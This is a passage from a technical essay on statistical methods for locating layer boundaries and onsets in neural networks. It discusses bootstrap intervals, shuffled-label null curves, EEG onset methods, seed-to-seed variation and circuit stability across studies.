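The choice of answers has almost no effect on the start, but the choice of settings can move it by two layers. The end is stable across settings but moves to layer 39 in almost a third of resamples. The energy gap is nearly level after layer 35, so a small change in the data can decide which layer has the maximum. Chen and colleagues summarise the end as 36.3 ± 1.9 layers, but "layer 35 or layer 39" would be more accurate. The recovery rate of 99.8% doesn't reflect this shift because it only counts layers inside the original zone.

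The resamples are good evidence that the rule's starting layer is stable. Chen and colleagues describe the gap before layer 23 as near zero with random fluctuations. If the gap were independent noise around zero in each resample, about one resample in ten would have three positive growth rates in a row before layer 23. None did, so the early fluctuations are probably a fixed pattern in the network or in the autoencoders, which differ from layer to layer.

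The 99.8% recovery rate measures how often the rule agrees with the zone it found on the full dataset, which Chen and colleagues call the "ground truth" in their results table. This is not a coverage rate, because a rule that always placed the start three layers too late would score just as well. Measuring coverage requires data in which the true boundary is known, such as a simulation.

The bootstrap also can't establish that the zone is a real transition. The energy gap grows 20.7-fold between layers 23 and 35, which is equivalent to steady growth of 29% per layer. Some of this growth may come from larger vectors, as in Reblitz-Richardson's noise measurements. Energy is a squared distance, so if all the features became 4.5 times as large over these layers, the gap would grow about 20-fold even if hallucinated and factual answers were no easier to tell apart. Every resample would show the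 same growth. Dividing the energy by the squared length of the feature vector would test this explanation.

Chen and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between the zone and the layers before it, but they had already chosen the zone because the gap grows there. They also trained hallucination detectors on features from different layers and tested them on a new set of questions. The AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random factual one, was 0.80 for layers 23 to 35, 0.79 for all layers and 0.78 for layers 29 to 41. Features from the zone are useful for detection, but moving the window six layers later lowers the AUC by only 0.02, so the scores barely support a boundary at layer 23.

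## Simulations in which the true onset is known

In a real network the true onset is unknown, so an estimate cannot be checked against it. A bootstrap shows how much the estimate varies across resamples, but the estimates could all be wrong in the same direction. To measure the error, a researcher has to simulate measurements that change at a known layer and compare the estimate with that layer.

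*One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations with a known onset to test onset rules, which place the onset at the first layer where a probe's score passes a threshold. Because a single high score can occur by chance, these rules often add a persistence requirement, meaning that the score must stay above the threshold for several consecutive layers. In one of the simulations, a rule requiring three consecutive layers still put the onset 19 layers too early.

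### Planting a signal in synthetic proteins

The simulation imitates the kind of network under study, a protein-structure model. A protein is a chain of units called residues, some of which line a pocket, a site where a small molecule such as a drug can bind. The probe has to use the network's vectors to identify the residues that line the pocket.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues generated 200 synthetic proteins of 40 to 90 residues each and labelled about 12% of the residues as pocket, in one unbroken run per protein. Each residue has a vector of 32 numbers at each of 65 stages, numbered from 0, that stand in for layers. Before a chosen stage, the vectors contain only noise. From that stage on, they also contain a pocket signal that lies along a fixed direction and strengthens smoothly. Any onset detected before the chosen stage is therefore false.

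To imitate cross-layer correlation, they made the noise at each stage a mixture of the previous stage's noise and a fresh random draw $\eta_\ell$:

$$\epsilon_\ell = \rho\,\epsilon_{\ell-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta_\ell$$

With $\rho = 0$, the noise is independent across stages. With $\rho = 0.9$, its correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring stages and about 0.35 between stages ten apart.

The probe's score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if the probe ranks every pocket residue above all the others. A random ranking scores about the share of pocket residues, here 0.12. The rule gave these onsets:

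| Planted signal | True onset | $\rho = 0$, three stages | $\rho = 0.9$, three stages | $\rho = 0.9$, five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weak | 20 | 22 | 1 | 20 |
| None | – | No onset | No onset | No onset |

The weak signal's onset is hard to locate because its scores stay close to the threshold of 0.132, ranging from 0.122 to 0.164 over all 65 stages. With independent noise, the rule found the onset two stages late, because the signal first had to grow. With correlated noise, a stage that scores high by chance tends to have neighbours that do too, and three such stages in a row near the start led the rule to report an onset at stage 1. Requiring five stages in a row instead of three removed this error.

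They also resampled the proteins to get a bootstrap interval for each onset, with its width in stages in brackets:

| Planted signal | $\rho = 0$, three stages | $\rho = 0.9$, three stages | $\rho = 0.9$, five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 to 20 (6) | 0 to 21 (21) | 20 to 21 (1) |
| Early | 5 to 5 (0) | 0 to 5 (5) | 1 to 5 (4) |
| Weak | 0 to 23 (23) | 0 to 22 (22) | 0 to 22 (22) |

For the clean signal, the three-stage rule found the correct stage, but the interval covered about a third of the network. This uncertainty could not be seen from the estimate alone, so Rahimimovassagh and colleagues treat an onset as unresolved if its interval spans a large part of the depth. By that standard, the weak signal is unresolved under every rule, including the five-stage rule that located it exactly.

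The bootstrap itself probably causes part of this width. The original curve already contains sampling noise, and each resample adds about as much again. Suppose the noise is roughly normal, comes mainly from the choice of test proteins, and pushes a stage without signal over its threshold in 5% of new studies. Resampling doubles the variance of the noise, so the same stage passes its threshold in about 12% of resamples. False early onsets are then more common in resamples than in real repeats of the study, so the lower end of the interval tends to be too low.

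A more serious weakness is that each cell of the first table contains a single onset, and Rahimimovassagh and colleagues don't state how many synthetic datasets they generated for each scenario. If they generated only one, the table shows that a three-stage rule can fail badly, but not how often it does. The exact recovery with five stages could be partly luck.

### Null curves from shuffled labels

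Error rates for the rule come from their real data instead. The model Boltz-1 predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules bound to them. Its main part has 48 layers, called Pairformer blocks. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues ran 1,820 targets (proteins with a bound molecule) through the model and kept 534 for testing the probes.

To find out what chance alone would produce, they destroyed the link between vectors and labels and repeated the analysis:

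1. Shuffle the pocket labels among the residues of each protein, so that every protein keeps its number of pocket residues.
2. Refit the probe at all 48 blocks with the same shuffled labels. The 48 scores form one null curve.
3. Repeat with new shuffles until there are $B = 100$ null curves.
4. At each block, sort the null scores and take number $\lceil 0.95(B+1)\rceil$, the 96th from the bottom, as the threshold. A new null score exceeds it with a probability of at most 5/101, or just under 5%.
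5. The onset is the first block of the earliest run of five adjacent blocks whose real scores all exceed their own thresholds.

Shuffling labels within each protein matters because pocket size varies. Shuffling them across proteins would also change the number of pocket residues in each protein, so the null curves would differ from the real one in that respect too. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues expect this to lower the threshold. In a language-model study with a label on every token, the equivalent would be shuffling labels within each text.

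The most important detail in step 2 is that each shuffle of the labels is held fixed across blocks. Vectors at neighbouring blocks are similar, so a shuffle that happens to be easy to fit at block 20 will probably be easy to fit at block 21 too. Holding the shuffle fixed keeps this dependence in the null curves. Drawing a new shuffle at every block would give equally good thresholds, but the null curves would contain far too few long runs.

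Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then counted how often the rule finds an onset in a null curve. They tested each curve against thresholds calculated from the other 99, because a curve that helps set its own thresholds is less likely to exceed them. The first row below gives the range over four groups of proteins, using the vectors for single residues. The second row gives the values expected from 48 independent blocks.

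| Consecutive blocks required | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False onsets in null curves | 68–71% | 22–32% | 12–17% | 5–9% | 4–7% | 3–5% | 2–4% |
| If blocks were independent | 91% | 11% | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.001% | <0.001% | <0.001% |

A three-block requirement gives false onsets over 20 times as often in the real null curves as it would with independent blocks, where it would be more than strict enough. A researcher who reshuffled the labels at every block would get results close to the second row and conclude that requiring three blocks was strict enough.

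This is stronger evidence against the three-layer rule than the synthetic error of 19 stages, because it comes from a real network and gives a rate. It is less precise about how many blocks to require instead, because a rate near 5% from 100 null curves has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Choosing the shortest requirement with a rate of at most 5% would give four, five or six blocks, depending on the group.

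The true rates may also be somewhat higher, because shuffling may make the null scores less variable than those of a real but uninformative set of labels. Residues that line a pocket tend to sit close together, and nearby residues probably have similar vectors, but shuffling scatters the labels along the chain. A useful check would be to slide each protein's labels along the chain by a random distance, which would keep most of the clustering, and see whether the thresholds rise.

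### When the signal is present from the first layer

The four groups of targets differ in whether the model could have seen related proteins in training and whether it could have seen similar pockets. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues planned to test whether pocket information appears later when both the protein and the pocket are unfamiliar. In every group, the scores exceeded the threshold at all 48 blocks, so the onset was always the first block, and they report the planned comparison as uninformative.

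The same could easily happen in a language model. On the Reblitz-Richardson dataset where probes did well in almost every layer, nearly any threshold would give a very early onset. An onset measured against chance also depends on the amount of data, because even a trace of information is detectable with enough test examples. In such cases, measuring against the first layer's score or against a probe on the network's input would be more useful.

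For this situation they had specified a second statistic in advance, when they had seen the results for only one group. If $M_\ell$ is the score at layer $\ell$, it is the first layer that reaches 90% of the gain over the first layer:

$$\ell_{90} = \min\left\{\ell : M_\ell \ge M_0 + 0.9\left(\max_{k} M_k - M_0\right)\right\}$$

The invented accuracy curve used earlier starts at 50% and peaks at 82%, so it reaches 90% of its gain at 78.8%. The first layer above that is layer 9, at the end of the rise. The statistic therefore marks the end of a change rather than its onset.

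Rahimimovassagh and colleagues calculated it for three sets of features, because Boltz-1 keeps one vector for each residue and another for each pair of residues:

| Protein family | Pocket | Residue vectors | Pair vectors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| Familiar | Novel | 22 | 27 | 26 |
| Novel | Familiar | 14 | 21 | 19 |
| Novel | Novel | 17 | 17 | 22 |

Novel pockets in familiar families come last in every column, and Rahimimovassagh and colleagues interpret only this part of the ordering. The agreement between columns is modest support for it, because the columns use the same proteins and the last column combines the other two. Even if the columns were independent and the order random, some group would come last in all three one time in sixteen.

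Differences in signal strength can make changes that begin at the same layer appear to begin at different layers. Suppose the scores of two groups both start rising at layer 20, one by 0.01 per layer and the other by 0.0025. With a threshold 0.02 above chance, the first group crosses at layer 22 and the second at layer 28. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues therefore proposed paired simulations that differ only in signal strength, to see how much delay strength alone can produce.

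On a noise-free curve, $\ell_{90}$ avoids this problem, because halving the whole gain leaves the 90% point where it was. With noise, it avoids the problem only partly, because the highest of 48 noisy scores is usually too high, which raises the 90% mark. This effect is largest relative to the gain when the gain is small. The group that comes last also has the weakest signal. With residue vectors, its median score is 0.230 at block 18, with an interval from 0.139 to 0.354, and its peak is only 0.270. The published values of $\ell_{90}$ have no intervals, but resampling the saved scores and recalculating the difference between groups each time would supply them without refitting any probes.

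The study has much better evidence about signal strength than about depth. At block 18, novel pockets in familiar families score 0.230, against 0.601 for familiar pockets in novel families. The novel pockets in familiar families also score lower than each of the other groups, and all nine of those differences remain significant after correction for the 18 comparisons. But the gap already exists after the first block, so the later blocks can't have created it.

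Some errors would escape all of these checks. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues first tried the newer Boltz-2, whose published weights lack 128 parameters that its published code expects. The missing parameters are initialized randomly, and the model runs without reporting an error. A layerwise curve from this model would partly reflect those random values, and neither a bootstrap nor shuffled labels would reveal the problem.

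### What brain recordings show about onsets

Neuroscientists have worked on the same problem of estimating an onset for decades. They often use electroencephalography (EEG), which records scalp voltages every few milliseconds, to estimate when the responses to two kinds of stimulus start to differ. Neighbouring time points are correlated, much as neighbouring layers are.

In 1991 Guthrie and Buchwald proposed testing every time point and counting the longest run of significant results. The run length needed for significance depends on the length of the recording and the correlation between neighbouring points. Piai, Dahlslätt and Maris, in *Statistically comparing EEG/MEG waveforms through successive significant univariate tests*, surveyed 58 studies that used the method. 10% reported calculating the correlation, and 7% also used a run length suited to their recording. The most common choice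 was 11 points, whatever the data. When Piai and colleagues split real recordings at random into two fake conditions, false positives became more frequent with shorter required runs, longer recordings and heavier smoothing. By the same reasoning, a required run length calibrated on 48 layers may be too short for a network with 80.

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Clifford and McNally (2020), in *Analyzing Event-Related Transients*, also found that three consecutive points left too many false positives and that five brought them down to the intended rate or below. This agreement is a coincidence and doesn't make five a general rule, because they chose these numbers to match their smoothing filter. The filter's half-second window contained five points at ten measurements per second, but would contain ten points at twenty measurements per second.

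Cluster-based permutation tests do not require choosing a run length from a table. *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data* (Maris and Oostenveld, 2007) sets out the general approach. In its usual form, the analyst compares the conditions at every time point, groups neighbouring points that pass a threshold into clusters, and adds up the test statistics in each cluster. The analyst then shuffles the condition labels many times, keeping each trial's time points together, and records the largest chance cluster from each shuffle. Keeping the time points together serves the same purpose as using the same shuffle for every layer.

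The null hypothesis of a cluster-based permutation test is that the conditions don't differ at any time. A significant cluster is therefore evidence that they differ at some time, but not that they differ at the cluster's first time point. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) warned in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data …* that researchers routinely read onsets from these clusters anyway. In their simulation, the estimated onset was too early in more than 20% of runs.

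The false-onset rates for Boltz-1 have the same limitation, since they apply to curves with no signal at any layer. For a persistence rule, we can roughly bound the probability that the onset is too early. Suppose the rule finds an onset in 5% of null curves, and any single layer without signal passes its threshold 5% of the time. An onset can be too early in two ways. A full run of five layers may occur by chance before the signal starts, with probability at most 5%. Or a run may begin before the signal and continue into it, which requires the last layer without signal to pass its threshold, also with probability at most 5%. The total probability of an early onset is therefore at most 10%, and in the second case the onset is no more than four layers early. The calibration does not limit how late the onset can be.

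### Threshold methods compared with changepoint detection

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues cite Rousselet's *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (2024), which measures both kinds of error and recommends changepoint detection. Rousselet simulated 50 trials of EEG-like noise and 50 trials of noise plus a signal that starts at 160 milliseconds and rises gradually to a peak at 250. He repeated this 10,000 times and estimated the onset with six methods.

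Five of the methods test each time point and take the first significant one as the onset. The maximum-statistic method compares every point with the largest value that chance produces anywhere in the recording. The two false-discovery-rate methods are meant to limit the share of false positives among the significant points. Cluster depth is a version of the cluster test that gives each point its own p-value. For the changepoint method, Rousselet used binary segmentation to look for two changes in the mean and variance of the squared test statistics, and took the first as the onset.

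| Method | Median error (ms) | Mean absolute error (ms) | Variance (ms²) | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoint | 24 late | 24.8 | 263 | 5.6% |
| Cluster test | 34 late | 34.0 | 166 | 0.3% |
| Cluster depth | 40 late | 41.5 | 582 | 3.0% |
| False discovery rate (Benjamini–Yekutieli) | 40 late | 42.5 | 981 | 5.4% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 late | 45.8 | 447 | 1.5% |
| False discovery rate (Benjamini–Hochberg) | 22 late | 48.6 | 3,777 | 32.3% |

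Changepoint detection had the smallest typical error, but its estimated onset was still 24 milliseconds late, about a quarter of the way up the signal's rise, because a gradual signal is hardly distinguishable from noise when it starts. If layerwise curves behave similarly, the estimated onset for a probe score that climbs over ten layers might be two or three layers late.

Averaging does not correct this delay. When Rousselet took the median onset of 20 simulated participants, the variance of the changepoint estimates fell from 263 to 16, but their median error stayed at 24 milliseconds. An interval that reflects only the variance would be narrow and centered too late. The delay cancels if we compare two groups with equally strong signals of the same shape, but the four protein groups in Boltz-1 don't meet that condition. Rousselet also points out that onsets defined as a fraction of the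 peak are late by construction, so Rahimimovassagh and colleagues are right not to call $\ell_{90}$ an onset.

The changepoint method had an advantage in this comparison, because every simulated dataset contained a signal and the method was set to find changes. Rousselet warns that it would also return onsets for conditions that don't differ. He suggests first testing for an effect, for example with the maximum statistic, and only then using changepoint detection to locate it.

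The results also depend on the noise. The cluster test put the onset too early in 0.3% of Rousselet's runs but in more than 20% of Sassenhagen and Draschkow's. Among other differences, Rousselet simulated noise at one electrode, while Sassenhagen and Draschkow used one participant's real recording and many electrodes. His ranking of the methods is therefore a useful guide for layerwise curves, but it may not hold for them. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues kept the threshold rule because they had registered it in advance, and they did not run a changepoint method on their synthetic proteins, which would have been the most relevant comparison here.

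### Planting signals in a language model

The synthetic proteins cover two levels of correlation, two onset positions and one depth. Noise present at one stage has mostly faded twenty stages later. Contributions to a residual stream tend to persist, so distant layers may be more strongly correlated than in the simulation. The calibration on real null curves comes from one protein model. Five layers is a reasonable starting value for a language model of similar depth, but the researcher should check it with null curves from that model. If the study measures only every second layer, the check has to use the same spacing, because five measurements then cover twice the depth.

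Null curves can't reveal how late a rule is when there is a signal. For that, a researcher could plant one in the language model's own vectors:

1. Save the vectors for real prompts at every layer, and give each prompt a random label of 0 or 1.
2. From a chosen layer on, add a small vector in a fixed direction to the prompts labelled 1, increasing its size with depth.
3. Train the probes and apply the full boundary rule, including the bootstrap interval.
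4. Repeat with new labels, and vary the chosen layer and the strength of the signal.

The noise then has the correlations of the real network, so the simulation doesn't require a formula for them. The results would show how often the estimate is too early, how late it typically is, and how often the interval contains the true layer. One could also compare a threshold rule with a segmented regression on the same planted signals. With 400 repetitions, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. For 48 layers, those repetitions require 19,200 linear probes, plus those for the thresholds and for any resamples that retrain the probes.

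Such a signal is still simpler than a real one. It lies along a single direction, and later layers never process it because the researcher adds it to saved vectors. If the researcher added it while the model runs, later layers could amplify or erase it, but the researcher would then know only the layer where it enters and not the shape of the curve after that point.

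## How far the boundary moves across seeds, models and layer grids

Redrawing prompts and planting signals both use vectors from a single trained network, so neither can show where the boundary would fall after retraining. Testing this requires several models that differ only in their training seed.

Suppose a researcher takes a measurement at one layer in $S$ such models, using the same $N$ prompts for each, and averages the results. The variance of the average is roughly

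$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation between models and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ the standard deviation between prompts. The prompt bootstrap estimates only the second term.

### Resampling seeds and prompts together

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained the 12-layer language model BERT-Base with 25 different training seeds. They also proposed the multi-bootstrap, which resamples models and test items together. It starts from a table with one row for each test item and one column for each training seed:

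1. Draw columns with replacement, as many as there are seeds.
2. Draw rows with replacement, as many as there are test items, and use the same rows for every drawn column.
3. Calculate the metric for each drawn column, then average over the columns.
4. Repeat, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the averages gives the interval.

Their main example compares two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT. One continues training on text with swapped pronouns, and the other trains from scratch on such text. Training from scratch gave a lower average bias score, 0.192 against 0.256. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the 60 occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Ignoring either source of variation would have made the difference look more certain than it was.

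The same experiment shows why repeating only the last stage of training is not enough. For each BERT model, Sellam and colleagues trained five small classifiers on top and averaged their bias scores. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 between BERT models, compared with about 0.05 if the models had been interchangeable, so roughly four fifths of the variance came from training BERT itself. Probes are also trained on top of a model, so the spread over probe seeds could likewise miss most of the variation. Accuracy on the same task varied by only about 1.2 percentage points between models, so stable accuracy doesn't imply that other measurements are stable.

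To apply the method to a boundary, the researcher replaces the metric in step 3 with the full boundary rule. It is better to find the boundary in each drawn model and then average the boundaries than to average the curves first, because the average curve rises smoothly if the models switch abruptly at different layers. The same thing happens when the switch varies between prompts. If each layer has several probes with different seeds, the researcher can average over them within each model, as Sellam and colleagues do for repeated fine-tuning.

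*The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis* proves that the multi-bootstrap works for metrics that average a score over test items, provided there are many items and many seeds. It conjectures that the method also works for metrics that behave like an average in large samples, such as AUC. A boundary that moves in whole layers probably doesn't behave this way, but the midpoint of a fitted sigmoid might.

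### What a handful of seeds can support

With few seeds, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. On average, the bootstrap variance is $(S-1)/S$ times the true variance, and the percentiles don't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from a few models. The table gives the approximate coverage for an average boundary, assuming that boundaries are normally distributed across seeds and that errors from prompts are negligible. The last two columns don't assume a normal distribution.

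| Training seeds | Real coverage of a 95% bootstrap interval | Chance that a new model falls outside the observed range | If all seeds agree, share of models that could still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | Up to 50% | Up to 63% |
| 5 | 85% | Up to 33% | Up to 45% |
| 10 | 90% | Up to 18% | Up to 26% |
| 25 | 93% | Up to 8% | Up to 11% |

The last column is a 95% upper limit. If five models all have their boundary after layer 8, the data are still compatible with almost half of all such models having theirs elsewhere.

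Very small p-values from a few seeds are also suspect. Sellam and colleagues used five seeds to test whether doubling BERT's training steps improves its accuracy on a language-inference benchmark, and found an average gain of 0.7 percentage points (p < 0.001). But if all five models improve, resampling the seeds can't turn the gain into a loss, so only noise from the test items can raise the p-value. A test that randomly flips the sign of each model's gain has 32 possible outcomes, so its one-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.031.

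A few seeds can show that a boundary is unstable more easily than they can show that it is stable. If two models that differ only in training seed have boundaries six layers apart, and each boundary has a narrow interval over prompts, those two models are enough to conclude that the seed matters.

### Layerwise results from repeated training

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed five of the MultiBERTs seeds for nine kinds of information, such as parts of speech, sentiment and topic. Each probe reads a weighted mixture of all layers and learns the weights $\alpha_\ell$ along with its other parameters. The paper summarises depth by the centre of gravity of these weights, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,\ell$.

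The centre of gravity varied little between seeds, but the directions that the probes used within the vectors were more than 80° apart (90° would mean they had nothing in common). Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that information can be found at a consistent depth even when each model represents it differently.

This is encouraging but indirect evidence about layer boundaries. They describe the variation as low without giving a number of layers in the text, and they measure a centre of gravity rather than a boundary. A probe that puts all its weight on layer 6 has the same centre as one that splits it equally between layers 2 and 10. If a probe spread its weight evenly over all layers after a boundary, moving the boundary by two layers would move the centre by only one.

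The depth of the centres also depended on the length of training. Early on, the centres for all nine tasks dropped into the lower half of the network. They then climbed, but did not settle at different depths for different tasks until about step 500,000 of 2 million. A boundary measured in a briefly trained model may therefore differ from the boundary in the finished model.

In *PolyPythias*, a more recent suite of models that generate text, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Their probes also combine all layers, and they report the results by training step, so the paper has no layerwise curves to compare. They do show how much the timing of changes during training varies across seeds. They summarised each model's weights with a set of statistics, fitted a model with five hidden states to these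 statistics, and recorded when each run moved from one state to the next. At 160 million parameters, the last three changes came at steps 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000 on average, with standard deviations of 800 to 1,600 steps. At 410 million, the first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps even after two runs that had gone wrong were excluded, so stability in small models is weak evidence of stability in larger ones.

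Small samples can miss failed runs. The two failed runs here both had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A random sample of five of the ten runs would have missed both 22% of the time.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The differences remained substantial when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights varied. Little material from training with multiple seeds is public for models of the size that interpretability researchers usually study. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained with different seeds, but their checkpoints are not public.

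*Logic Before Language* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of layers across training seeds. It calculates CKA, a score for how similarly two layers represent the same inputs, for every pair of layers in a model. The resulting patterns had an average correlation above 0.99 between three seeds.

A correlation this high shows that the overall pattern is stable, but a boundary could still have shifted. For example, suppose two 48-layer curves both rise by 1 point per layer, but one jumps an extra 5 points after layer 20 and the other after layer 24. Their correlation is 0.996 even though their boundaries are four layers apart, because the steady rise accounts for most of the variance in both curves.

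### Layers that change with the probe seed

More studies retrain the probes than retrain the network. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), probe accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2 with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another, so the best layer changed even though the network was the same. Another measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the vectors, separated the layers clearly and was stable across five seeds. This measure reflects the probe's complexity as well as its errors, so it can still distinguish layers when accuracy is near its ceiling.

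*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes how any later measurement at "the best layer" changes when the layer with the highest value changes with the seed. The result then depends more on which layer happened to be selected than on the model.

Some papers report the spread in a curve's height but not in the position of a boundary. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) plots probe performance at each layer with bands of two standard deviations over five probe seeds. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) picks the layer and type of features with the best average over three seeds, then lists each seed's accuracy there. For the base version of Gemma 4 E4B, the accuracies were 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. With differences that large, the best layer might well have been different for each seed, but the paper doesn't list the best layer for each one.

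None of these studies gives an interval for a boundary across training seeds, although others may. Estimating one for a small model would take little computation. Probing every layer of all 25 MultiBERTs takes 300 linear probes, or 1,500 with five probe seeds, which is fewer than the 2,610 that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues ran.

### Five depths or twenty-one

Researchers can compare different models without repeated training, as Lombardo and colleagues did with phase boundaries in eight models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) go further in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* by putting an interval on a difference in onset between two kinds of task.

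The experiment used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of questions. Three sets require retrieving a fact, and three require reasoning in several steps. Each combination of model and question set is a cell with 500 questions. The disagreement on a question is how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. A probe predicts from the last token of the prompt whether the disagreement will be above the cell's median. The onset is the depth at which the probe's AUC reaches 0.65 (guessing would give 0.5).

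Before running their study, Ghosh and colleagues wrote down their rules and their hypothesis that onsets would be earlier for retrieval than for reasoning. They planned to measure at five depths: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the network. In the 22 cells with valid probes, the average onset was 13.6 percentage points of depth later for reasoning than for retrieval (95% interval 2.3 to 27.3), so the hypothesis passed under their rule.

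They still judged the result fragile. The onsets took only three values (25, 50 and 75%), and an exact permutation test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.052. Dropping two reasoning cells reduced the gap to 6.1 points. If there were 11 cells of each kind, only one set of onsets fits these figures: ten retrieval cells at 25% and one at 50%, and six reasoning cells at 25%, three at 50% and two at 75%. Moving one cell to the next measured depth would then change the gap by 2.3 points, which is also the distance between zero and the lower end of the interval.

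They then remeasured the same questions at 21 depths, spaced 5% apart, and required two consecutive depths to pass the threshold. The gap grew to 21.3 points, with an interval from 9.7 to 33.1 and a permutation p-value of 0.004.

Part of this increase probably comes from the grid. A rule applied only at certain depths places an onset at the first of those depths after its true position, so onsets at 5% and 20% both become 25%. Rounding the 24 finer onsets up to the coarse grid shrinks the gap from 21.3 to 17.3 points. The coarse grid made the estimate less precise and moved the two groups closer together, because it was too coarse to show how early the retrieval onsets were. In a 28-layer model, the coarse grid's points are seven layers apart. Even the finer grid skips some layers, and no analysis of its values can recover a difference smaller than the spacing.

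The finer analysis is not independent confirmation, because it reuses the same models, questions and answers, and Ghosh and colleagues state that they designed it after seeing the first result. If the questions happened to be biased towards the hypothesis, that bias would also affect the results at 21 depths.

### Cells that share models and tasks

The onsets by question set show where the gap comes from. The last column is the highest AUC at any depth, averaged over the models.

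| Question set | Kind | Onsets (% of depth) | Average onset | Average peak AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, popular subjects | Retrieval | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.92 |
| PopQA, obscure subjects | Retrieval | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.91 |
| SimpleQA | Retrieval | 5, 5, 15, 15 | 10 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | Reasoning | 30, 40, 60, 60 | 47.5 | 0.71 |
| MATH, easier levels | Reasoning | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 | 29 | 0.81 |
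| MATH, harder levels | Reasoning | 5, 5, 5, 15 | 7.5 | 0.84 |

Without GSM8K, the gap falls to 12.6 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 25.8. The harder mathematics problems have onsets as early as the retrieval questions, which is difficult to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning starts later.

Ghosh and colleagues don't specify what their bootstrap resamples, but resampling cells while keeping their onsets fixed gives almost exactly the published interval. This treats the 24 cells as independent, but they come from five related models, two of which share their pretraining, and six question sets. If something about the wording of GSM8K delays the onset, it will do so in every model tested on it.

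The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. For a claim about these six question sets, the natural unit is the model, and the evidence is fairly consistent. In all four models with onsets for both kinds of question, the average onset is later for reasoning, by 9 to 33 points. For a claim about retrieval and reasoning in general, the unit is the question set, and there are only three of each kind. Of the 20 ways to divide the six averages into two groups of three, two give a gap at least as large as the observed one, so the one-sided p-value is 0.10. With three sets of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. More kinds of task would lower that limit, but more models would not.

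### An early onset can come from the wording of the question

Ghosh and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words of each question and gives more weight to rare ones. The probe at the onset layer scored lower than this classifier in 12 of the 24 cells and tied with it in one more. Those 12 cells included 9 of the 11 retrieval cells.

An onset at 5% of depth is therefore poor evidence that the network has computed anything about its own knowledge by then. Questions about obscure people may contain unusual names, and the first layers could pass that information to the last token. A narrower interval or a finer grid would locate this early signal more precisely, but wouldn't make it better evidence of self-knowledge. One remedy is to define the onset as the first depth where the probe clearly beats the bag-of-words classifier. All 24 cells have such a depth,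 because Ghosh and colleagues excluded cells without one, but many of the retrieval onsets would come later.

Differences in signal strength could also explain the gap. In the table, question sets with a higher peak AUC always have earlier onsets. As with the protein pockets, a fixed threshold could produce this pattern even if every signal started at the same depth. An AUC of 0.65 is about 39% of the way from guessing to the average retrieval peak of 0.88, but 70% of the way to the average GSM8K peak. A pattern across six question sets can't prove that strength is the cause, and retrieval may really start earlier. A threshold at the same fraction of each cell's gain, like the 90% point in the protein study, would help separate the two explanations.

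The study found no clear effect of model size. Larger models tended to have slightly earlier onsets, but the rank correlation was −0.22, and its interval, from −0.56 to 0.21, included zero.

### How much discovered circuits vary

Researchers have studied instability more thoroughly for circuits than for boundaries. A circuit is a small set of connections (edges) between a network's components that together produce some behaviour. To find one, researchers typically score how much each edge matters on each prompt, using patching or a faster approximation of it. They then average the scores over prompts and keep the edges that pass a cut-off.

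Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this process under many conditions on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Averaged over models and tasks, the results were:

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
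|---|---|---|
| Prompts, redrawn with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Prompts, newly generated | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Wording of the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. Two 20-edge circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 14 edges.

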